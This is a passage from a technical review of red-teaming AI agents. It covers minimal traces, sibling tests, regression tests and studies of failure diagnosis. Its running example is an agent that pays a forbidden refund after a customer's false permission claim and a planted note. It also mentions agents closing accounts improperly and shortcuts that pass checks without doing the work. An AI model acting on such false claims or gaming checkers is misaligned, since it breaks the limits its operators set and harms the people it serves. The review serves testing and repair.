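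The thresholds suit frequent errors better than rare ones. With three siblings and three attempts at each, an error that occurs in 60% of runs meets the standard for agent behaviour 99% of the time. An error that occurs in 10% of runs has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of not appearing in any of the nine, and the verdict would then be "specific to the task". For rare violations, the tester should run each sibling more often and report its failure rate instead of a yes or no.

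The siblings can also be faulty. Before using a new task, ProbeAgent checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate model then reads the instructions and the checker. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks, the first two checks rejected 349 candidates, and the model rejected another 638. The most common fault was a shortcut that earned a pass without doing the work. Huang and colleagues still found a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format in six of the 20 finished environments they examined by hand.

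For the refund failure, suitable siblings might include:

- another large refund, with different products, order numbers and wording;
- a request to close an account, which needs a supervisor's permission for that account;
- a request to send out a confidential file, which needs the owner's permission for that file.

Each sibling would contain an old permission for something else and a false claim of permission. Running a matching version without the old permission shows how often the agent fails anyway. If the agent fails in 18 of 30 runs of a sibling and in 17 of 30 runs without the old permission, the sibling reveals a different problem from the refund failure.

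Siblings can also show that separate failures have the same cause. ProbeAgent grouped 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness and wrote descriptions for 536 groups. Two people judged 30 failures, accepting the assigned description 90.0% of the time and rejecting a similar but wrong one 83.3% of the time. But most groups contained a single failure, and only 27 included failures from more than one combination. Shared causes may be less common than broad labels such as "incomplete work" suggest, although the method's settings also affect how finely it divides the failures.

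### Checking the fix

After the shop changes something, the tester should re-run the minimal trace, the full original run, the siblings, and harmless cases in which the agent ought to act. The harmless cases should resemble the failure. For the refund, one could be a $240 request with a genuine approval for that order and an old approval for another order.

Suppose the shop tries four fixes:

- a narrow instruction, which states that the approval for the old order doesn't cover the $240 order, and gives both order numbers;
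- a ban on all refunds above $100;
- a check in the refund tool, which rejects a refund above $100 unless the approval system contains an approval for that order;
- a general instruction that only an entry in the approval system, for the exact item concerned, counts as permission.

These invented results, each out of 30 runs, show how the fixes might differ:

| Case | No fix | Narrow instruction | Ban | Check in the tool | General instruction |
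|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal trace, violations | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full original run, violations | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Refund sibling, violations | 17 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Account sibling, violations | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| Genuine approval, refunds paid | 29 | 29 | 0 | 29 | 28 |

The narrow instruction works on the minimal trace and the run it came from, but fails when the order numbers change. The ban prevents every forbidden refund but also stops the legitimate ones. The check in the tool reliably enforces the refund rule, but it doesn't change how the agent treats claims of permission, so the agent still closes accounts that it shouldn't. The shop would do best to combine the check with the general instruction.

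When a tool blocks refunds, the tester should also count the agent's attempts. The checker counts only completed refunds, so it would report zero violations even if the agent tried to issue a refund in 18 of 30 runs. The check also has to add up all refunds on an order, so the agent can't avoid it by splitting a refund into smaller ones.

Re-running the full original run matters most when the failure has several causes. If a fix deals with the three messages but not the planted note, the minimal trace passes but the full run still fails. The tester can then shorten the full run again with the fix in place to find the second cause.

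Siblings are much less useful if the person writing the fix has seen them, because the shop could make them all pass by adding one line to the instructions for each. The tester should keep a few back for a final check, and write new ones after using those.

### What to keep as a regression test

A regression test is a test that developers repeat after every change, to catch an old fault that has returned. The simplest version for an agent is the minimal trace with its checker. That isn't enough to repeat the test a year later, or to understand why it fails. For the refund failure, the tester should store:

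- the full record needed to repeat the run, with a hash of its starting state (a short code that a program computes from the data and that changes if the data change);
- the minimal trace and the full transcript;
- the checker and the criteria for the same failure;
- the number of runs and failures for each version tested, before and after the fix;
- the diagnosis, with the edits and placebos that tested it;
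- the siblings and harmless cases;
- the number of runs and the number of failures that should raise an alarm.

ReplayRCA uses the hash to check that its task generator still reproduces the stored starting state. If the states differ, it does not score the run, because a change in the environment could be mistaken for an improvement in the agent.

The alarm needs a threshold because the fixed agent may still fail occasionally. Suppose the agent fails 5% of the time and the test raises an alarm when at least five of 30 runs fail. The chance of a false alarm is then 1.6%. If a later change raised the failure rate to 30%, the test would miss it only 3% of the time. But in a round of 50 such tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55%, so developers should repeat a failed test with fresh runs before they look for a new fault.

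A stored history also becomes less realistic as the agent changes, because it contains the old agent's messages and tool calls, and a new model might never have reached that point. Continuing from the stored state shows only how the new model handles the old situation. The tester should also run the task from the beginning, with the same customer and database, to see whether the new model gets into that situation.

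## Whether minimal traces make failures easier to diagnose

Shortening the refund run takes roughly 250 continuations. This is worthwhile if reading three events instead of the whole conversation makes someone more likely to find a change that stops the forbidden refund. There is good evidence that programs can cut many failed runs to a few steps, and that models reading full transcripts often blame the wrong step. There is much less evidence that the shortened runs lead to better diagnoses.

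### Three measures of an easier diagnosis

"Easier" can mean that more diagnoses name the correct cause, that each diagnosis takes less time, or that more of the resulting fixes work. One of these can improve without the others. A reader of the three-event trace might decide within a minute that the agent believed the customer, when it had mixed up the two orders. Another reader may identify the correct cause but write an instruction that the agent does not follow. A manager can also stop the violation by banning all refunds, without knowing what caused it.

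Diagnosis time should include the time spent shortening the trace as well as reading it. Annotators working for Barke and colleagues took 20 to 24 minutes to mark the decisive step in a failed run. For similar runs, a minimal trace can save at most that much human time, but producing it takes many hours of machine time.

The hardest test for a plausible but wrong diagnosis is whether the fix works. In *VERSE*, a language model reads a coding agent's failed runs, edits the agent's harness, and names the failing tasks it expects each edit to fix. Across 18 experiments, only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next training run. On separate validation tasks, the edits turned 148 failures into successes and 134 successes into failures, counting only changes that recurred on a rerun.

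Naming the right step and explaining it are separate skills. *TrajAudit* tested its diagnosis method with several models on failed coding runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right step most often, in 55.9% of runs, but gave the right explanation in only 45.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right step less often, in 52.0% of runs, but gave the right explanation more often, in 52.9%.

### Why agreement with annotators is a weak measure

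Most studies score a diagnosis by comparing it with a step that people have marked. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used dataset of this kind, with failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

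Ma and colleagues' review of labelled failures showed that a run can contain several errors while a single label identifies only one, so a mismatch with the label isn't always a mistake.

A method can also match many labels while ignoring what happened in the runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound in this kind of test. If annotators usually mark late steps, a program that always names the last step will score well. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that the decisive errors in their 486 failed runs often came in the middle or later part, because agents gather information before acting on it.

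Safety violations make this shortcut especially easy, because the tester discards everything after the violation, so the forbidden action always comes last. If annotators mark the forbidden action, such as the $240 payment, as the mistake, a program that always names the last event gets every case right without explaining any of the failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore reports each method's gain over a baseline that uses only position.

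Step agreement also favours short traces. A random guess picks the labelled step 0.8% of the time in a 129-step trace and 12.5% of the time in an eight-step trace that still contains it. Shortening could therefore raise the score without making the failure easier to diagnose.

Labels that mark where a run went wrong are more trustworthy when someone has tested them by correcting the marked step. For *TrajAudit*, annotators marked the earliest decisive error in 102 failed coding runs. In a random sample of 30, they replaced the marked step with a corrected one, without consulting the reference solution, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded. This supports the labels, but the study reports no comparison reruns that kept the original step, and changing a different step might also have worked.

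### How far VERSE could shorten failed runs

The most detailed evidence on shortening comes from a replay study in *VERSE*. The study used about 300 programming tasks, each with one successful and one failed run by the same coding agent. A second model, the supervisor, received the task, the recorded run and the failing tests, but not the reference solution.

The supervisor proposed which steps to keep. A program reran the commands and file edits from those steps in a fresh environment, let the agent continue until it stopped, and ran the task's tests. The program accepted a selection from a failed run only if exactly the same tests failed as before, and a selection from a successful run only if the agent solved the task again.

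| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the study | 298 | 299 |
| Share with an accepted shorter version | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Median steps in the full run | 129 | 127 |
| Median steps in the shorter version | 8 | 4 |

In most cases, the program accepted the supervisor's first proposal. One run of 103 steps, which failed 14 tests, shows why the strict criterion mattered. The supervisor proposed eight steps and then 12, but the program rejected both selections because each reproduced only five of the failures. It then accepted a different selection of 12 steps that reproduced all 14. A checker that accepted any failing test would have stopped at the eight steps and missed nine of the 14 failures.

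The shorter versions may still contain unnecessary steps, because a model chose which steps to keep and nobody then tried deleting each one. It is also unclear how much the kept steps contributed to the failure. A coding task counts as failed until the agent solves it, so an agent that finds the task hard may fail the same tests from almost any starting point. The study doesn't report how often the agent fails them after a fresh start or after eight randomly chosen steps. Safety violations such as making a forbidden refund are less prone to this problem, because the agent has to take an action to commit them.

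### What a model finds in a full transcript

The same study planted errors in successful runs to see which ones caused failure. It made 3,868 valid tests, each adding one of 15 kinds of fault to one run. Overall, 35.7% of the faults made the run fail. The share was 44 to 50% for faults in tool calls, logic and code edits, and 6.7% for faults in the context available to the agent. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure 99.2% of the time, and truncating the context did so 0.4% of the time. Two faults together caused failure in 81.0% of runs.

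The experimenters knew where each fault was, so they could check how well the supervisor found it by reading. On 1,354 of the runs that failed after a planted fault, the supervisor named the exact step 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time.

| Planted fault | Runs | Exact step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted tool arguments | 135 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Subtly wrong fix | 252 | 73.8% | 76.2% |
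| Broken format in a tool call | 162 | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Decisive edit deleted | 90 | 4.4% | 87.8% |
| Run ended too early | 169 | 0% | 100% |
| Retry duplicated | 244 | 0% | 3.7% |

The exact score is too strict for faults that remove something. When a run ended too early, the supervisor always named the message right after the gap, which is a sensible answer. Its errors on duplicated retries are harder to justify, although it spread its answers over the whole retry loop. Excluding those cases, the supervisor came within one step of the fault about 69% of the time.

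The supervisor was better at recognising the kind of fault than its location. It listed an average of 2.9 possible kinds per run. The list included the right one in 98.7% of runs, and the first choice was right in 62.0%. On another 208 failed runs, with natural failures marked by people, it named a marked step 22.6% of the time, compared with an expected 9.7% for random guessing.

Its diagnoses were still useful for repair. One edit at the diagnosed step turned 50.3% of the 298 failed runs into successes, and up to five edits raised this to 67.1%, with an average of 1.65 edits. Each repair had to work in two replays, which excludes many lucky successes. But the study reports no placebo, so we can't tell how many runs would have passed twice without an edit.

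These results show how well a model diagnoses failures from long transcripts. The study didn't ask the supervisor to diagnose the shorter versions, so it has no figure for them to compare with the 36.9%.

### Whether shortening improved the fixes

If minimal traces help, an optimizer that receives them should write better harness edits. *VERSE* tested its parts by switching some off and measuring how many new programming tasks the coding agent then solved. The parts included attribution, which uses shortening to propose the steps that caused a failure, and the training audit, which records which failures disappeared and which came back after each round of edits.

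| Parts in use | Main models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.0% | 32.7% |
| All except the training audit | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| No attribution, shortening or training audit | 35.8% | 30.9% |
| None of the added parts | 34.0% | 29.3% |

The second and third rows give the better comparison for attribution and shortening, because neither version has the training audit. Together, attribution and shortening added 0.9 percentage points with the main models and subtracted 0.6 with the smaller models. Both columns fall by about two points when attribution and shortening are removed along with the training audit, so that comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

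Each figure comes from a single run of the optimizer, and its standard error reflects only variation across repeated tests of the finished harness. For three of the four figures in the second and third rows, that error alone is between 0.8 and 1.4 points. The table reports the harness with the best validation score. With the main models, the last harness the full system produced solved only 32.1% of the tasks, fewer than the version without any of the added parts.

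So these experiments don't show that attribution and shortening help, and they can't separate the effects of the two. A cleaner test would remove the shortening but keep attribution and the audit, and would repeat the whole optimization several times.

### Condensing a transcript without re-running it

Two other methods make a transcript easier to read without testing whether a shorter run still fails. *TrajAudit* hides most tool output, which makes up 74.9% of the text in its 102 coding runs. It keeps outputs that contain code changes or words such as "error" and "exception", and replaces the rest with markers that the diagnosing model can open. The model also starts with a guess based on the failing test.

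This method identified the right step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods. Removing the hiding lowered accuracy to 38.2% and the share of correct explanations from 52.9% to 36.0%. Removing the preliminary guess lowered accuracy to 34.3%.

These results suggest that irrelevant text hurts diagnosis. But the model used more tokens per case with outputs hidden (138,200 on average) than without hiding (86,200), so the benefit can't come from processing less text in total. It may come from making the model decide which outputs to open. A reader who has a minimal trace but can't return to the full transcript doesn't get to make that choice.

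TrajDebug, a method from Qi and colleagues, summarizes earlier steps at different levels of detail, then looks for errors step by step. It accepts a suspected error only if it can quote both the mistaken statement and the instruction or fact it contradicts. It also sets aside errors that the agent later corrected with little extra work.

In a study of 50 failed runs, annotators found 381 errors, but only one per run was critical. Of the other 331, the agent repaired 62%, and another 7% had no effect, such as a miscount that no later decision used. The remaining 31% persisted to the end of the run. A full transcript therefore contains, on average, more than six errors besides the critical one. This is a good reason to use deletion tests, which should remove many of the harmless errors.

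TrajDebug's average accuracy over seven test sets was 34.1%, compared with 25.7% for the same model reading the transcript directly. A stronger model can make up much of that difference. On 400 customer-service runs, TrajDebug scored 52.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.5% by reading the transcripts directly.

Accuracy also fell with run length. The other methods in the comparison were right on 35 to 50% of short runs but on fewer than 15% of the longest ones, where TrajDebug stayed above 20%. This is limited evidence that shortening helps, because long runs contain more errors and may come from harder tasks. A shortened run's failure wouldn't necessarily be as easy to diagnose as one in a run that was short to begin with.

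Truncating text is risky. When Qi and colleagues replaced the summaries with truncated text, TrajDebug's average accuracy on two sets fell from 38.6% to 17.6%. Direct reading scored 30.1% on similarly truncated text, so some of the drop must come from how TrajDebug's other stages handle it.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses helped agents, by adding each one to the agent's instructions and re-running the failed task. The agent had failed 28 of 100 coding tasks. It solved nine of these with TrajDebug's feedback and eight with feedback from direct reading. The comparison doesn't include re-runs without feedback, which could also have solved some of the tasks.

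The methods differed more clearly when the agent received feedback from earlier failures and then attempted tasks it hadn't seen. TrajDebug's feedback raised success by an average of 5.7 percentage points over three sets, compared with 0.3 for feedback from direct reading. The samples were small, though, and the published percentages imply that TrajDebug's gains were only two, five and three tasks.

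### What a minimal trace can leave out

A minimal trace keeps what is needed to produce the failure but may omit what a reader needs to explain it. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test file after a user writes that the tests for an old feature are obsolete. Re-executing the recorded commands deletes the file with or without the user's message, so the message looks irrelevant, like the customer's claim in the refund run, and a shortening procedure can drop it. The trace then shows an agent deleting tests for no apparent reason, and a reader may conclude that the agent was trying to cheat.

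The replay method in *VERSE* has this risk too. It may also partly explain why faults in the context rarely caused failure, since the agent could react to missing context only once it was acting live again.

Testing each shortened history with the live agent, as in the refund case, keeps any context that changes the failure rate, but shortening can still remove evidence that would rule out a wrong diagnosis. Suppose one of the routine events shows the agent correctly refusing another large refund because nobody had approved it. Deleting this event leaves the failure rate at 60%, so the minimal trace omits it. A reader might then think the agent had never understood the rule.

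A theorem in *VERSE* helps to separate what reading, deleting and editing can each contribute. It assumes two possible causes with prior probabilities λ and 1 − λ, each of which needs a different repair. The overlap β₀ measures how similar the available evidence would look under the two causes. It is 1 if the evidence would look the same either way and 0 if the evidence reveals the cause. If the reader only re-analyses this evidence, the chance of choosing the wrong repair is at least

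λ(1 − λ)β₀²

If the reader runs n new checks with overlaps of at most ρ₁, ..., ρₙ, and then uses the results as well as possible, the chance of a wrong repair is at most

½ × β₀ × ρ₁ × ... × ρₙ

In the refund case, the agent either believes the customer's claim or mixes up the orders. Suppose both are equally likely before anyone reads the transcript, and the transcript has an overlap of 0.8. Even the most careful reader then has at least a 16% chance (0.25 × 0.8²) of choosing the wrong repair.

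Deleting events 3 and 6 in turn doesn't help to choose between these causes, because the failure rate would drop by the same amount under either one. The overlap for these checks is therefore 1. Replacing event 3 with a general note about approvals can distinguish them, since the expected failure rate is about 60% under one cause and 5% under the other. The overlap for one run is √(0.6 × 0.05) + √(0.4 × 0.95), or 0.79. For ten independent runs it is 0.79¹⁰, or about 0.09, so the chance of a wrong repair is at most about 4%.

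Shortening therefore helps this diagnosis only indirectly, by leaving two events to edit instead of eight, which makes the decisive test easier to think of and run. The tester can avoid most of the harm from lost context by giving the reader the minimal trace with each event linked to its place in the full transcript.

### Requiring a small case before accepting a diagnosis

In *Why Do Prefetchers Fail?*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) use minimal cases to test explanations of prefetcher failures. A prefetcher is a part of a processor that predicts which data a program will need and fetches it early. The researchers assign one AI agent to each instruction that keeps missing its data, and accept the agent's diagnosis only if it comes with a small program that runs and reproduces the failure.

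In one example, an instruction in the compression program bzip2 often had to wait for data. The evidence covered 38 million instructions and filled a log of 50 million lines. An obvious explanation was that the prefetcher couldn't handle this access pattern, in which case the designers would need to add a new mechanism.

The agent wrote a 159-line program to generate similar memory requests and a 239-line model of the cache. In the simulator, only 10.5% of the prefetch requests reached the cache because the request queue was full. The original log showed the same congestion. Sun and colleagues therefore attributed the failure to limited cache space and a crowded queue and didn't build a mechanism for a missing pattern.

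The agent wrote this small case from scratch, whereas ddmin would have deleted parts of the original. The agent needed an explanation to write it, and the simulation could have contradicted that explanation. The finished prefetcher beat three designs by human experts, but that result reflects the whole procedure, so the contribution of the small cases is unknown. The simulator also repeats a case exactly, which a language-model agent doesn't.

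Agent testers could adopt the same rule. Someone who claims that the shop's agent mixes up orders would have to write a new, short conversation with two orders and no false claim by the customer. If the agent then makes the forbidden refund about as often as in the original, that supports the diagnosis. If it rarely does, the diagnosis is probably wrong or incomplete.

### Evidence from people

The studies so far used language models as readers. In *On the Use of Delta Debugging to Reduce Recordings and Facilitate Debugging* (2015), Hammoudi, Burg and colleagues pointed out that they could find no published test of whether delta debugging helps programmers, despite more than 15 years of work on the technique. As a warning, they cited earlier research by Parnin and Orso on tools that narrow down which lines of code might contain a fault. Researchers had mostly assumed, without testing it,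 that such tools make programmers' work easier.

Hammoudi and colleagues shortened recordings of user actions on faulty web pages. On 30 examples from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the shortened recordings averaged 17.1% of their original length. The researchers then gave full and shortened recordings to 20 computer science students and reported that the students located and corrected faults significantly faster with the shortened ones, and no less successfully.

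This would be the most direct evidence that shorter traces help people, but the retraction of a later paper by the same four researchers and a fifth author is a serious reason for caution. That journal paper, on the same subject, was *Facilitating debugging of web applications through recording reduction* (Hammoudi, Alakeel and colleagues, 2017). The editors retracted it after a University of Nebraska-Lincoln investigation provided evidence of fabricated data. Four of the five authors agreed to the retraction, and the fifth hadn't responded to the journal.

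The retraction notice doesn't mention the 2015 paper, so it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the student experiment. But the two papers share a subject and four authors, so the 2015 result is weak evidence until an independent group repeats it. Even if the result is sound, it would apply to web pages that behave the same way each time, where the shortened recording leads straight to the faulty code, and not necessarily to agents. Hutter and Pradel's study of AgentStepper involved agents, but it tested summaries and file histories, not shortened runs.

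### The missing trial

None of the studies in this section compares minimal traces with the transcripts that unstructured red-teaming leaves behind. The comparison needs at least three groups of readers, who receive one of the following for each failure:

- the full transcript;
- a random excerpt as long as the minimal trace, always including the safety rule and the violation;
- the minimal trace.

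The random excerpt controls for length, since a short text might help simply by taking less time to read. If readers do as well with random excerpts as with minimal traces, the deletion tests add nothing. A fourth group could receive the minimal trace with links to the full transcript, to measure how much the missing context matters.

The study should use failures from both ordinary red-teaming and automatic searches, and a program or person should have confirmed that each one is a real safety violation. Each reader should see a given failure only once, and the groups of readers should be similar in skill so that skill doesn't explain the result. The study should report results for people and language models separately, because a model may cope better than a person with long traces but worse with missing context.

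Each reader names a cause and proposes one change. The experimenters apply the change to the full original run, not the minimal trace, continue it 30 times, and compare the results with 30 continuations of the unchanged run. A diagnosis counts as correct if the change clearly lowers the violation rate, the agent still completes its legitimate task, and the change also works in related tasks that the reader hasn't seen. The experimenters also record the time taken, with and without the time spent shortening the run.

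The number of cases depends on the difference that the trial should detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of correct diagnoses in two groups, and p̄ is their average, each group needs about

n = (z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.96, for a significance level of 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 40% of diagnoses from full transcripts and 60% of those from minimal traces are correct, n is 97 per group, so three groups need 291 diagnoses. Detecting a difference between 45% and 55% would take about 390 diagnoses per group. Correcting for all three pairwise comparisons raises n in the first example from 97 to about 130.

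Using the same 97 failures in every group would make the comparison fairer. Scoring three diagnoses and one unchanged run for each failure takes 11,640 continuations. Shortening adds about 24,000 more if each failure needs as many as the refund case did. At five minutes per continuation, the total is about 3,000 hours of running time, or two and a half days on 50 copies of the environment. People would need less time to read the 97 full transcripts, 32 to 39 hours at 20 to 24 minutes each.

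The trial has to include failures for which shortening did not work. In *VERSE*, 63 of the 298 failed runs had no accepted shorter version. Such runs may be harder to diagnose in any form, so leaving them out of the minimal-trace group alone could give that group easier cases. The experimenters should therefore choose the failures before shortening any of them, and give readers in the minimal-trace group the full transcript whenever shortening fails.
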